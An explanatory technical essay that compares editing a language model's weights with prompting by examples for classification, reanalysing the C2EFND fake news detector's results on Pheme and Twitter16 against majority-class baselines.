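# Teaching a language model new classification judgements: knowledge editing compared with in-context learning

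## Editing weights and prompting with examples

Knowledge editing makes a small, targeted change to a trained language model so that it answers certain questions differently and all others as before. Most research on it concerns facts, such as updating a model to name the United Kingdom's new prime minister. A smaller body of work applies the same methods to classification, where the model has to assign an input one of a few labels, such as real or fake for a news item. In-context learning is a much simpler option for classification. It puts worked examples in the prompt and leaves the model unchanged, so it needs no training and anyone who can write a prompt can do it. Editing is therefore worth the extra effort only if it works better than prompting or improves results when added to it.

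### One news item, two routes

In an invented example, a fact-checker has marked the post "The mayor of Port Ellery has resigned over the bridge collapse" as fake, and someone wants a language model to use that judgement.

One way to teach the model a new judgement is to put the Port Ellery post and its label in the prompt, before a second post that needs a label. *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method, in which a template turns each input and label into a line of text. The last line omits the label, and the model supplies it. Prompting with no labelled examples is called zero-shot, and prompting with a handful is called few-shot. The examples can be the same for every query, or a search program can pick the ones most similar to the query from a labelled pool (retrieved examples). Either way, the model's weights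 don't change, so the Port Ellery post affects only prompts that include it.

The other method changes the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. The post and its label become a training pair, an input with a desired output. *Lifelong Evolution* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pairs each news item with a one-sentence reply that gives its label, and trains the model until that reply becomes probable. Afterwards, the prompt doesn't need to include the post. The change applies to every later query, including queries unrelated to Port Ellery.

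### Inside the model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of transformer blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. The attention layer moves information between positions, so the vector for "resigned" can include information from "mayor". The feed-forward layer processes each token's vector separately. After the last block, the model computes a probability for every possible next token.

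Zhou and colleagues write the feed-forward layer as

f(x) = σ(x·W_fc)·W_proj

where x is a token's vector. The matrix W_fc stretches it into a longer vector, σ is a simple non-linear function (one common choice sets negative numbers to zero), and W_proj brings the result back to the original length. The stretched vector usually has four times as many entries as x, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, it has 14,336.

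Researchers who edit model weights often interpret this formula as a key-value store. Each column of W_fc is a key, and multiplying x by it measures how well x matches. Each row of W_proj is a value, and the layer's output is the sum of all the values, weighted by how well their keys matched. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) looked for evidence of this in a 16-layer model. They sampled 160 keys, collected the 25 text fragments that activated each key most, and asked annotators what the fragments had in common. The annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every key, such as text about television shows for one key in the top layer.

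If the layer is a store, changing a judgement means changing the value returned for one key. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes editing this way. The Port Ellery post produces a key, and the editor looks for a change to the second matrix that gives this key a new output while leaving the outputs for other keys unchanged.

The key-value picture is a useful recipe for editing, but it is easy to take too literally. Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activates between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 keys in a layer, and that in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every value in it, so a single slot rarely holds the answer. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 edits into one location of a model at a time, covering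 160 locations in Llama 3 8B, including attention modules. Success on the edited items was near-perfect at nearly every location, so an edit that works in a layer is weak evidence that the old judgement was stored there.

### How a text generator gives a verdict

Researchers get a verdict from a generative model, which has no separate output for each label, by comparing the probabilities of the label words. Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, give the model a statement such as "Soil absorbs oil" and check whether "True" or "False" is more probable as the next word. Suppose that after the Port Ellery post a model gives "real" a probability of 0.12 and "fake" 0.09, with the remainder spread over other tokens. The verdict is "real", by a margin of 0.03.

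With a margin that thin, an edit that makes "fake" more likely after any post will also correct this one. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) found in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* that fine-tuning an image classifier on a single picture removed many errors, and suspected that this may have shifted the model's overall preference among classes. Similarly, *Collaborative Evolution* (2025) cites findings that prompt examples help mainly by showing the right spread of inputs and labels. Either effect can raise accuracy without the model learning much about what makes a post false.

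### The families of editing method

Fine-tuning is further training by gradient descent on new pairs. Constrained fine-tuning also limits how far each weight may move. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) clamps each weight to within a small distance ε of its original value after every training step. The limit is meant to keep changes in behaviour small, but it does not reliably do so. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) cites earlier experiments in which such limits failed to prevent serious degradation after training on a single example.

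Yang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning's poor reputation in knowledge editing was partly undeserved. Earlier implementations trained on one edit until the model had memorised it, then moved to the next, and the later edits overwrote the earlier ones. Making repeated passes over all 1,000 edits raised success from 75.3% to 99.7% for one unconstrained variant. The constrained variant's success stayed near zero even with repeated passes, which they attribute to training only on the last token of each answer. This limitation should matter less when the answer is a one-word label.

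Locate-then-edit methods first test which layer and token most affect an answer by corrupting the input and restoring the model's internal states one at a time. They then solve for a weight change at that layer. The best-known are ROME, which makes one edit at a time, and MEMIT, which makes thousands together. MEND, a related method, trains a second network to convert an ordinary fine-tuning gradient into a weight change. All of these methods overwrite original weights, as fine-tuning does.

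Other editors leave the original weights frozen and train new ones beside them. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes T-Patcher and CaliNET as adding neurons to the feed-forward layers. Zhou and colleagues add a whole feed-forward layer for each news event. Liu and colleagues classify methods that add parameters as "parameter-preserving", while *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) classifies them as parameter-modifying. The second classification makes more sense for a comparison with prompting, because the new weights are trained and act on every query, so the model as a whole is no longer frozen.

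In-context editing is the only family here that does not change the model's parameters. The prompt states the new fact and then asks the question. If the prompt contains nothing else, the model tends to give the new answer to neighbouring questions too. Zheng and colleagues therefore put up to 32 demonstrations first, each showing how some other new fact should and should not apply. Their example is the false statement that the musician Sylvano Bussotti plays jazz.

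- A *copy* demonstration repeats the question about Bussotti and answers "jazz".
- An *update* demonstration words it differently and still answers "jazz".
- A *retain* demonstration asks about a different musician and keeps the original answer.

Zheng and colleagues mix the types in the ratio 1:3:4, so a full prompt has four copy, twelve update and sixteen retain demonstrations. The retain type matters most. When they removed it in tests on GPT-J (6 billion parameters), the share of neighbouring questions still answered correctly fell from 77.0% to 11.5%. Removing the update type cut success on paraphrases from 95.2% to 73.8%, and removing the copy type had little effect. The demonstrations make the prompt long. Youssef, Seifert and Schlötterer (2026) measured about 959 prompt tokens per edit in *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs*.

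In-context editing is easy to confuse with in-context learning. To edit in context, a researcher would tell the model that the Port Ellery post is fake, then ask about that post or a rewording of it. For in-context learning, the researcher would show the model the post as one example of the task, then ask about a different post.

### A fact, an item's label and a rule

Parameter edits differ in the same way. An editor might add a fact, such as that the mayor of Port Ellery is still in office, or the label of one item, such as that a particular post is fake. The editor might also try to add a rule that improves verdicts on posts nobody has labelled. Only the rule is a new classification skill. Storing a thousand item labels in a model's weights helps when old rumours resurface, but it doesn't help the model judge new ones.

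Training on labelled items could produce any of the three, and success on the edited items does not show which one it produced. *EasyEdit* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports an extreme case in which GRACE, a method that keeps its edits in a lookup table attached to the model, gave the intended answer to 99.2% of edited questions but only 0.4% of their rewordings.

Santurkar and colleagues came closest to editing a rule directly, though in images. They took one photograph of a police van on a road, replaced the road with snow, and changed a single layer so that the classifier processed "snowy road" as it had processed "road". The classifier then made fewer errors on several other kinds of vehicle in snow, and its accuracy on 246 ordinary test images containing snow fell only from 92.3% to 91.1%. But a person had marked which part of the picture mattered. A post labelled "fake" has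 no such marking, so training on it could teach the model that reports of resignations are fake, or reports of bridge collapses, or anything about Port Ellery.

The standard measures of editing suit facts and item labels but can mislead about rules. Wang and colleagues define an edit's scope as the inputs whose correct answers it affects, and they want the model's answers to all other inputs to stay the same. A post about an election in another country is outside the scope of the Port Ellery edit. If the model's verdict on that post changes from wrong to right, the change counts as a success on a classification test but as a failure on a locality test.

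### The measures on one table

In a hypothetical set of 100 posts, 40 are fake and 60 are real. An editor trains the model on the 40 posts it got wrong.

| True label | Verdict "fake" before | Verdict "real" before | Verdict "fake" after | Verdict "real" after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake (40) | 20 | 20 | 34 | 6 | 16 | 2 |
| Real (60) | 20 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 14 | 4 |

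Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, rises from 60% to 84%. F1 for the label "fake" is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "fake" verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of fake posts that get that verdict). Before the edit, both are 20/40, so F1 is 0.50. Afterwards, precision is 34/44 and recall is 34/40, so F1 is 0.81.

Accuracy and F1 both need a baseline for comparison. A program that always answers "real", the most common label, gets 60% accuracy. This is the majority-class baseline, and the unedited model only matches it. A program that always answers "fake" gets only 40% accuracy, but its F1 of 0.57 is higher than the unedited model's. So a rise in F1 on its own may mean only that the model now labels more items as fake.

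Efficacy is the share of edited items on which the model now gives the intended answer, here 30 of 40, or 75%. Relapse, as Gupta and colleagues define it, is the share of previously correct answers that the edit makes wrong, here 6 of 60, or 10%. With 30 answers corrected and 6 made wrong, accuracy rises by 24 points, from 60% to 84%. All the corrected answers are on posts that the editor trained on, so the 84% is not evidence that the model learned a rule.

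Measuring generalisation and locality requires further posts. If the editor rewords the 40 edited posts and the model gives the right verdict on 26 of the rewordings, generalisation is 65%. Stricter tests also include cases that an edit implies. For example, after correcting "Furnishings make noise" to False, Gupta and colleagues check the model on "Inanimate objects cannot make noise". Locality is measured on posts that the edit should not affect. If 45 out of 50 such posts keep their old verdict, right or wrong, locality is 90%.

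### What a fair comparison needs

Comparing an edited model with an unedited one, both without examples, leaves out the cheap alternative. A fair test crosses the two.

| Prompt | Frozen model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | Starting point | Editing alone |
| The same few examples each time | Few-shot prompting alone | Editing plus few-shot prompting |
| Retrieved examples | Retrieval alone | Editing plus retrieval |

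Comparing the results within a row shows how much editing adds to a given kind of prompt. Testing whether editing can replace prompting requires comparing the edited model without examples to the frozen model with them. An edited model can easily outperform the frozen model in every row and still do worse in this second comparison.

All six cells should draw on the same labelled pool, with the test posts kept out of it. This is hard to arrange because an editing method can train on hundreds of posts, while a prompt may have room for only eight. Retrieval narrows the gap, since any post in the pool can be added to the prompt when a similar query arrives. The frozen model with retrieved examples is therefore the most important baseline for an editing method to beat. Extra material, such as encyclopaedia entries about the people in the news, also has to go to both sides, or the test will measure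 the effect of the entries along with that of the editing.

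## Writing labelled news items into a language model

Zhou and colleagues built C2EFND (Continuous Collaborative Emergent Fake News Detection), a fake news detector that writes labelled posts into the weights of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model. The posts come from two Twitter collections and arrive grouped by news event, in chronological order. One collection runs from the Ferguson unrest of 2014 to the Germanwings crash of 2015. At each event, the system has to judge posts about something that no earlier label covers. It should still judge posts about earlier events correctly, because old rumours come back.

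### Choosing posts and fetching descriptions

People label only a small part of each event. To pick the first 10%, Zhou and colleagues run every unlabelled post through RoBERTa, a small language model that turns the text into a vector. They then add up the post's distances to all the posts labelled so far:

s(x) = Σ_j ‖E(x) − E(x_j)‖

Here E(x) is the post's vector, and the sum runs over a memory bank of labelled posts. The posts with the largest totals go to human annotators. At the first event the bank is empty, so posts are chosen at random. The bank holds at most 400 posts. When it overflows, a clustering program sorts the posts into 400 groups and keeps the post nearest the centre of each group.

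The total distance is only a rough guide to novelty. If each vector were a single number and the labelled posts sat at 0 and 10, a new post at 5 would have a total of 10, while new posts at 12 and 13 would have totals of 14 and 16. The rule would select the posts at 13 and 12 first, although they are near duplicates and the post at 12 is closer to a labelled post than the one at 5 is. The rule can therefore use the labelling budget on a cluster of similar outliers.

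A language model also lists the key entities in every post about the event, labelled or not, and the system fetches a description of each entity from Wikipedia. The descriptions contain no verdicts on the posts, but they may include information that a detector working on the day would not have had. For example, a 2025 search about a 2014 shooting returns articles written long after the event, unless the system requests old versions.

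### The two templates

Zhou and colleagues turn this material into training pairs with two templates.

| Edit | Role given in the system prompt | Input | Reply to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | A knowledge assistant that takes in new information | Entity: {entity} {description} | Understood. {entity} is {description}. |
| News item | A fact-checking assistant that decides between real and fake | {news} | This is a {label} news. |

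The Port Ellery post would be an input of the second kind, with "This is a fake news." as its reply. Training then minimises the loss

L_edit = −Σ log P(y | x; θ_R, θ_proj)

where x is an input and y its reply. The trained parameters are θ_proj, which belongs to the new feed-forward layers, and θ_R, which belongs to a router that chooses among them.

The loss on a reply is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of its words. Suppose the model gives "This is a" a joint probability of 0.9, then "fake" 0.3 and "news." 0.99. The loss is 0.11 + 1.20 + 0.01 = 1.32. Nearly all of it comes from the label, so training on the news template mainly raises the probability of the label, as intended.

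The entity template looks much weaker because its input already contains the description, so the model can produce the reply by copying. The prompt in an ordinary fact edit contains a question but not the answer, so the answer has to come from the weights. Llama 3 8B Instruct can repeat a sentence from its prompt without any editing, so the entity pairs may teach it little beyond starting its reply with "Understood". This is an inference from the template, as Zhou and colleagues report no test of whether the edited model can recall a description that is missing from its prompt.

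### One new expert per event

C2EFND uses a mixture of experts to keep events separate, so that later edits don't overwrite earlier ones. In this design, several feed-forward layers sit side by side and a router sets how much each contributes. According to *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026), frontier models use it to store more parameters without more computation per token.

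When a new event begins, the method adds a feed-forward expert at layer 26 of Llama's 32 and trains it on that event's labelled posts and entity descriptions. The original layer and the experts for earlier events stay frozen. The method edits W_proj, the second matrix of the feed-forward layer. In Llama 3 8B, this matrix has 14,336 × 4,096 entries, or about 59 million, less than 1% of the model. Five events would add about 294 million trained weights.

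The router multiplies a token's vector by a trained matrix to get one score per expert. A softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

R(x) = softmax(W_gᵀ·x)

For example, scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 become weights of about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Only the two experts with the largest weights run.

Freezing an old expert preserves what it has learned, but posts may stop reaching it because all events share a router that keeps training. In the step-by-step algorithm, each new expert trains only on the current event's material. If the router does too, it gets no training signal to keep sending Ferguson posts to the Ferguson expert. The printed loss instead sums over the whole memory bank, which would give the router some training on old posts. The two descriptions don't quite match, and the difference could considerably affect how well the model classifies old rumours.

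### The output formula

Zhou and colleagues print the output of the combined layer as

h(x) = (f₀(x) + Σ r_i·f_i(x)) / (k₁ + 1)

where f₀ is the original layer, f_i is an expert, r_i is its router weight and k₁ is the number of selected experts, here 2.

If both selected experts still equal f₀ and have weights of 0.7 and 0.2, the output is (1 + 0.7 + 0.2)/3 = 0.63 times f₀. Read literally, the formula therefore shrinks the layer's output by more than a third before the experts are trained. The selected weights add up to at most 1, so with unchanged copies the output can't exceed 0.67·f₀. If the experts started at zero, the output would be 0.33·f₀. Zhou and colleagues don't state how they initialise new experts.

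The formula divides by 3, as a plain average of three layers would, but it also multiplies the experts by weights that sum to less than 1. Dividing by 1 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 1.9 instead would return exactly f₀.

This analysis relies on the formula as printed, and the code may differ. The formula is loosely typeset, since the original sum runs over j while its terms carry the subscript i. The shrinkage might also do little harm in practice. A transformer block adds the feed-forward output to the vector passing through it, so a smaller output at one layer doesn't shrink the whole vector, and training could compensate. With the weights above, two identical experts would each have to return about 2.2 times the original output to restore it. Until they did, the shrinkage would affect every query, including those not about news, and would make the edited model differ from the frozen one in a way unrelated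 to the labels.

Similar systems avoid the problem. *LEMoE* (Wang and Li, 2024) adds the weighted expert outputs to the original output without dividing. *MEMOIR* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025) also adds, and it starts the new matrix at zero, so the layer's output is unchanged until training begins. *Scaling Continual Learning to 300+ Tasks with Bi-Level Routing Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes a router that keeps only the selected experts and then rescales their weights.

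### The small classifier and the learning rounds

Llama works with a much smaller classifier built from three RoBERTa encoders. One encodes the post, another encodes its Wikipedia descriptions, and the third encodes a rationale written by the edited Llama. The rationale covers the text, its plausibility and the facts before giving a conclusion. Zhou and colleagues protect this classifier against forgetting more directly than they protect Llama, by retraining it on old posts from the memory bank and penalising it when its outputs differ from those of its previous version.

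The two models then produce labels for each other:

1. Llama judges each unlabelled post, with its entity descriptions and eight similar labelled posts in the prompt. RoBERTa judges the same post separately.
2. If the verdicts agree and RoBERTa's confidence is at least 0.85, the post goes into a clean pool with that label. All other posts go into a noisy pool.
3. People label the noisy posts with the lowest confidence, with the share set at 5%.
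4. Llama gets further edits from the new human labels, and RoBERTa trains on the clean pool and the memory bank. Both then judge the noisy pool again.

Zhou and colleagues stop after three rounds, and RoBERTa alone labels the posts still in the noisy pool. In their largest event, with 7,428 posts, the clean pool grew from 4,633 posts in the first round to 6,459 in the third. The accuracy of the full system therefore depends partly on RoBERTa, and is by itself weak evidence of how well the edits to Llama work.

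Labels from the clean pool never enter Llama's weights, but they can appear in its prompt as examples. Zhou and colleagues reason that edits need accurate labels, whereas prompt examples mainly need to be relevant. This is sensible, but it means the prompts can draw on more posts than the edits do. They define the test set as the unlabelled posts of each event, so posts that people label during the rounds should be removed from it. The reported split, with 20% of each event for training and validation and 80% for testing, suggests that this happens but doesn't confirm it.

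Most of C2EFND's design appeared earlier in *Collaborative Evolution*, a paper from the same group. That system had the same two kinds of model, the same pools and the same rounds, but it used a frozen Llama and no human labels for new events. Its first prompts used posts from a news search, each labelled with a randomly chosen synonym of "real" or "fake". C2EFND added both human labels and weight edits, so comparing the two systems can't isolate the effect of editing.

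### Other editors that add memory

C2EFND most closely resembles LEMoE, which Wang and Li designed for long series of factual edits. They first tested what goes wrong with a fixed set of experts, the design of their earlier system, *MEMoE* (Wang and Li, 2024). They made 1,000 edits to Llama 2 7B in 100 steps, using four experts. Nearly every edit worked immediately after its step, but only about 60% still worked at the end, and some of the earliest were almost entirely lost. The router also sent many inputs to a different expert in testing than in training.

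Wang and Li made three changes. They trained a new expert for each batch of edits and then froze it. They gave each expert a key vector, which they also froze afterwards, and chose experts by comparing these keys with an embedding of the whole input. Finally, they grouped similar edits into the same batch. Putting a conventional router back into the finished system cut efficacy on 1,000 edits from 0.82 to 0.70, and success on rewordings from 0.59 to 0.43.

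C2EFND has an expert for each event, and it needs no extra step to group posts because those about one event already resemble each other. But its router is close to the conventional kind. If Wang and Li's result carries over to news, routing is the most likely reason C2EFND would lose performance on old events.

Storage is another limit. Wang and Li had computing resources for only five experts, and the two news collections have five events each, so neither study shows how the design would perform with fifty. *LadderEdit* (2026) explains that separate modules take up more space with every edit, while in a shared memory of fixed size later edits compete with earlier ones. As a compromise, it keeps a separate module for each edit but compresses some of them.

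Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, use a switch instead of a blend. They copy the second feed-forward matrix, W, and train only the copy, W′. For an input that produces the activations a, they compute

Δ(x) = ‖a·(W′ − W)‖

which measures how far the copy's output differs from the original's. If Δ is above a threshold, the copy replaces the original matrix. Otherwise the original runs alone. The threshold is the smallest value seen on any edited item, and an extra loss term pushes the values for edited and unrelated text apart. When Wang and colleagues removed this term, locality after 1,000 edits to Llama 2 7B fell from 1.00 to 0.72, although efficacy rose from 0.77 to 0.84. C2EFND's loss has no such term. Its choice of layer does have a precedent here, since layer 26 also worked well for WISE, while the first two layers and the last did badly.

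A switch can also fail. In the MEMOIR experiments on Llama 3 8B Instruct, the model that C2EFND edits, WISE's efficacy fell from 0.92 after one edit to 0.66 after 1,000 and 0.43 after 15,000. MEMOIR still reached 0.87 after 15,000 edits by training a different subset of the new matrix's columns for each edit and using the overlap between subsets to recognise rewordings. In *HoReN*, Fang, Xie and Ran (2026) attribute such declines to routing, which can't reliably match a reworded query to the right edit. Their method moves the query a short way towards the stored edits, then compares vectors by direction alone. Moving the query all the way would also match unrelated queries to edits.

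| System | Added memory | Selection | Layer output for an unrelated query |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2EFND | One expert per event | Two largest router weights | Original blended with the selected experts |
| LEMoE | One expert per batch of edits | Best match with an expert's key | Original plus one expert |
| WISE | An edited copy of one matrix | Threshold on Δ | Original alone |
| MEMOIR | One matrix that starts at zero | Threshold on overlap | Original alone |

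Wang and Li measured a locality of 1.00 for LEMoE, so an expert that is always active need not spoil unrelated answers. A switch that activates edits only for certain queries also has a serious drawback for classification. WISE and MEMOIR are designed to use the original model unless a query resembles an edited item, so they should classify a fake post on a new subject just as the original model would. A new rule for telling fake from real has to apply to posts on any subject. C2EFND allows this because what its experts learned from labelled posts can affect the classification of any post.

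### Editing or fine-tuning

*Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, treats locality and generality as the distinctive features of knowledge editing. Some editing methods train for both explicitly. For example, the objective in *REPAIR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has one term for the edited items, one for paraphrases and one that penalises changes on unrelated text. C2EFND's loss has only the term for edited items, and Zhou and colleagues measure accuracy on news posts but not whether editing affects answers to unrelated questions.

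*Learning from models beyond fine-tuning* (2023) instead distinguishes fine-tuning from editing by purpose. Fine-tuning prepares a model for a particular task, while editing updates its stored knowledge. By that standard, the entity pairs count as edits and the labelled posts as fine-tuning. However, the survey also classes adding parameters beside a frozen model as editing, which would make all of C2EFND editing.

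The distinction between fine-tuning and knowledge editing is small in practice. Yang and colleagues adapted ordinary fine-tuning of one projection matrix, at layer 22 in Llama 3 8B, into an editing method that outperformed specialised ones and remained effective through 100,000 edits. C2EFND trains the same kind of matrix four layers later, in an added expert. It is probably best described as fine-tuning added parameters on a schedule taken from lifelong editing. This is still a parameter edit in the broad sense, but fine-tuning for a task should improve verdicts on unlabelled posts, so such an improvement would be weak evidence that more narrowly targeted methods such as ROME or MEMIT could do the same.

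## Results of the fake news edits against prompting

Zhou and colleagues tested C2EFND on two Twitter collections, Pheme and Twitter16, which cover five events each. Pheme has 5,802 posts about the Ferguson unrest, the Ottawa shooting, the Sydney siege, the Charlie Hebdo attack and the Germanwings crash. Twitter16 has 12,475 posts, about 60% of them on Hurricane Sandy. They set aside 80% of each event's posts for testing, or about 4,600 posts from Pheme and about 10,000 from Twitter16.

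Most of the results are for the whole system, which relies heavily on the small classifier, but one experiment tests the language model alone. It compares Llama 3 8B Instruct with and without the edits under three kinds of prompt: no examples, eight random examples (four real and four fake), and the eight labelled posts that best match the query's wording.

### Six settings

The table gives accuracy, with F1 in brackets. Gains are in points of accuracy.

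| Prompt | Twitter16, frozen | Twitter16, edited | Gain | Pheme, frozen | Pheme, edited | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 61.0% (0.471) | 61.8% (0.475) | 0.8 | 44.2% (0.518) | 45.3% (0.531) | 1.1 |
| Eight random examples | 66.0% (0.706) | 68.1% (0.732) | 2.1 | 60.4% (0.739) | 61.6% (0.751) | 1.2 |
| Eight retrieved examples | 67.2% (0.725) | 70.6% (0.759) | 3.4 | 65.9% (0.761) | 70.2% (0.797) | 4.3 |

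Editing helps in every row, but examples help much more. Without editing, retrieved examples add 6.2 points on Twitter16 and 21.7 on Pheme.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the edited model "clearly outperforms the other configurations". This is true when both models get the same prompt, but prompting alone works better than editing alone. The frozen model scores 67.2% and 65.9% with retrieved examples, while the edited model scores 61.8% and 45.3% without examples. With eight random examples, the frozen model still scores higher than the edited model without any, so prompting is the better choice if only one of the two methods can be used.

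Editing and retrieval combine well. On Pheme, editing alone adds 1.1 points and retrieval alone adds 21.7, but together they add 26.0, about 3 more than the sum. On Twitter16, they add 2.6 points more than the sum. The edits therefore seem to change the weights in a way that helps the model mainly when the prompt also contains relevant examples.

### Comparison with a constant answer

Neither collection is balanced, so these scores need a majority-class baseline. Zhou and colleagues don't give one, but it can be calculated from the label counts. Their counts for Pheme contain a few errors (for example, the real and fake posts for one event don't add up to its total). *LLM-Enhanced Rumor Detection via Virtual Node Induced Edge Prediction* (Tao, Wang and Jiang, 2026) lists counts for the same five events that do add up, with 3,830 posts in the class that C2EFND treats as real and 1,972 in the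 class it treats as fake.

A program that always answers "real" would therefore get 66.0% accuracy on Pheme, and an F1 of 0.795 if "real" is the positive class. (The uncorrected counts give 66.6% and 0.800.) Five of the six Pheme settings fall below 66.0%, including the frozen model with retrieved examples, at 65.9%. Only the edited model with retrieved examples does better, by 4.2 points of accuracy and 0.002 of F1. These margins are approximate because the mix of labels in the test posts may differ slightly from that in the whole collection.

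Plain RoBERTa's scores on the first Pheme event are good evidence that "real" is the positive class. Its accuracy is 75.8% and its F1 is 86.3%. A program that always answered "real" would get almost exactly these scores if 75.8% of the test posts were real, and about 75% of the event's posts are. RoBERTa probably gave every post the same answer.

The main results point the same way. If A is accuracy and F is F1, the correctly labelled positive posts make up this share of all posts:

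TP = F·(1 − A) / (2·(1 − F))

For the edited model with retrieved examples, the share of positive posts is 0.797 × 0.298 / 0.406 = 0.585. Only 34% of Pheme's posts count as fake, so the positive class can't be the fake posts.

All six settings beat the 53.6% that a model would score on Twitter16 by always answering "fake", the most common label. However, the share of fake posts varies between events, from 19% in the second to 86% in the third. Giving every post the more common label for its event would score 63.3%, which is more than the edited model scores without examples. Retrieved examples can reveal which label is more common, since posts with similar wording often concern the same event.

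### Which posts the edits correct

The same formula shows where the Pheme gains come from. Subtracting TP from accuracy leaves the correctly labelled fake posts, and dividing each figure by the size of its class gives the share of that class the model got right.

| Prompt | Real posts correct, frozen | Real posts correct, edited | Fake posts correct, frozen | Fake posts correct, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
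| No examples | 45% | 47% | 42% | 42% |
| Eight random examples | 85% | 88% | 13% | 11% |
| Eight retrieved examples | 82% | 89% | 34% | 34% |

These figures assume that the F1 scores cover all posts pooled together and that the test posts have the collection's mix of labels. A result from another paper gives the figures some support. In *LLM-based Few-Shot Early Rumor Detection with Imitation Agent*, Zeng, Shao and colleagues (2025) gave the unedited Llama 3 8B Instruct only the first post of each Pheme thread and measured a macro-F1 (the average of the two labels' F1 scores) of 0.457. The first row of the table implies 0.43 for the frozen model.

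If the figures are right, almost all the benefit of editing on Pheme is that the model correctly labels more real posts. The best setting still misses two in three fake posts, the same as the frozen model with the same prompt, which is disappointing for a fake news detector. The gain is more than a shift towards answering "real", though, because that alone should have made the model miss more fake posts. This seems to happen with random examples, but it didn't happen with retrieved ones.

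The calculation can't show which label is positive on Twitter16, but the positive class accounts for about 3.1 of the 3.4 points gained there with retrieved examples.

### What "fake" means in Pheme

Pheme's original labels mark whether a post is a rumour, meaning a claim that nobody had confirmed when it began to spread, not whether it is true. Apart from the slips, the counts of "fake" posts in C2EFND match Tao and colleagues' counts of rumours. According to *ISBC* (2026), which uses the same 5,802 posts, 1,008 of the 1,972 rumours turned out to be true, 393 were false and 571 were never verified, so about half of the "fake" posts were accurate.

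Because "fake" means "rumour" in this task, a perfect fact-checker who called only the false rumours fake would score 73% on Pheme. Calling the unverified rumours fake as well would raise the score to 83%. To score higher, a model has to learn that the label also covers true rumours.

Larger unedited models have the same problem. Tao and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Plus a basic prompt and reported results for each event. Weighted by event size, these results show that DeepSeek-V3 recognised 25% of the rumours and 85% of the other posts, for an accuracy of 64.5%. Qwen-Plus recognised 90% of the rumours and 27% of the other posts, for an accuracy of 48.3%. Labelling every post "not a rumour" would be more accurate than either model. Tao and colleagues attribute the contrast between the models to differences in training, with one cautious and the other aggressive, but an ambiguous question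 would produce the same pattern.

It also helps explain why examples are so valuable on Pheme. Eight labelled posts show the model what "real" and "fake" mean in this dataset, which it couldn't work out from factual knowledge alone. Edits on labelled posts should be able to teach this convention too, and it is about the simplest rule they could teach. But the edits add only 1.1 points without examples, which is fairly strong evidence that they didn't write the rule into the weights in a form the model could use unaided.

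Labels may also need revision as an event develops, as *A Dynamic Knowledge Update-Driven Model with Large Language Models* (2025) points out. Its model stores what it learns in an external knowledge graph, where changing an entry requires no training.

### The edits inside the full system

After the fifth event, the complete C2EFND system correctly classifies 82.5% of posts from all Pheme events and 88.2% of posts from Twitter16, compared with 70.2% and 70.6% for the edited Llama. Most of the difference must come from the small classifier.

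Zhou and colleagues removed one component at a time on Pheme and measured accuracy on all the events seen so far. Without the edits, accuracy was 2.4 points lower after the first event and 2.6 points lower after the fifth. Without examples in Llama's prompt, it was 4.0 to 5.2 points lower. Removing the Wikipedia descriptions lowered it by 1.9 to 2.5 points, about as much as removing the edits. The spread across runs is mostly between 1 and 1.5 points, so the edits probably help, but the order of the smaller effects is uncertain.

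Accuracy over successive rounds of learning supports the same conclusion. On the Hurricane Sandy posts, Llama's accuracy rose from 67.5% in the first round to 69.3% in the third, and peaked at 69.6%. The small classifier's accuracy rose from 80.2% to 88.1% over the first three rounds. Llama's gain came from both further edits and better prompt examples, so the further edits alone may account for less than 2 points.

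In the group's earlier system, *Collaborative Evolution*, a frozen Llama 3 8B improved through prompting alone from 60.4% to 67.4% on Twitter16 between the first and second rounds. By the second round, posts on which both models agreed had replaced the arbitrarily labelled examples in its prompt. The data split was different, so the figures aren't directly comparable with C2EFND's, but the gain was larger than the edited model's over five rounds.

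Zhou and colleagues also trained RoBERTa, which is far smaller than Llama, on the labelled posts from all the events so far, without using a large language model. It scored 78.2% on Pheme and 74.8% on Twitter16, beating the edited Llama with retrieved examples on both. ARG, a small classifier that uses rationales from a frozen language model, reached 83.2% on Pheme after the fifth event, slightly above the 82.5% of the full C2EFND. ARG had an advantage because it was retrained on every old post, while C2EFND keeps at most 400.

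C2EFND is most useful when labels are scarce. With labels for 5% of the posts, it scored 79.2% on Pheme, against 74.0% for ARG. That experiment doesn't separate the effect of the edits from that of the other components, and the rounds of automatic labelling are at least as likely to have caused the gain.

### Why editing alone adds so little

One possible explanation is a mismatch between the training template and the test prompt. The edits teach the model to reply "This is a fake news." to a bare news item. The prompt in *Collaborative Evolution* instead ends with a question about whether the news is more real or more fake and a request for a one-word answer. If the C2EFND test used similar wording, the edits would have raised the probability of "fake" after "This is a", while the test measured its probability at the start of a reply.

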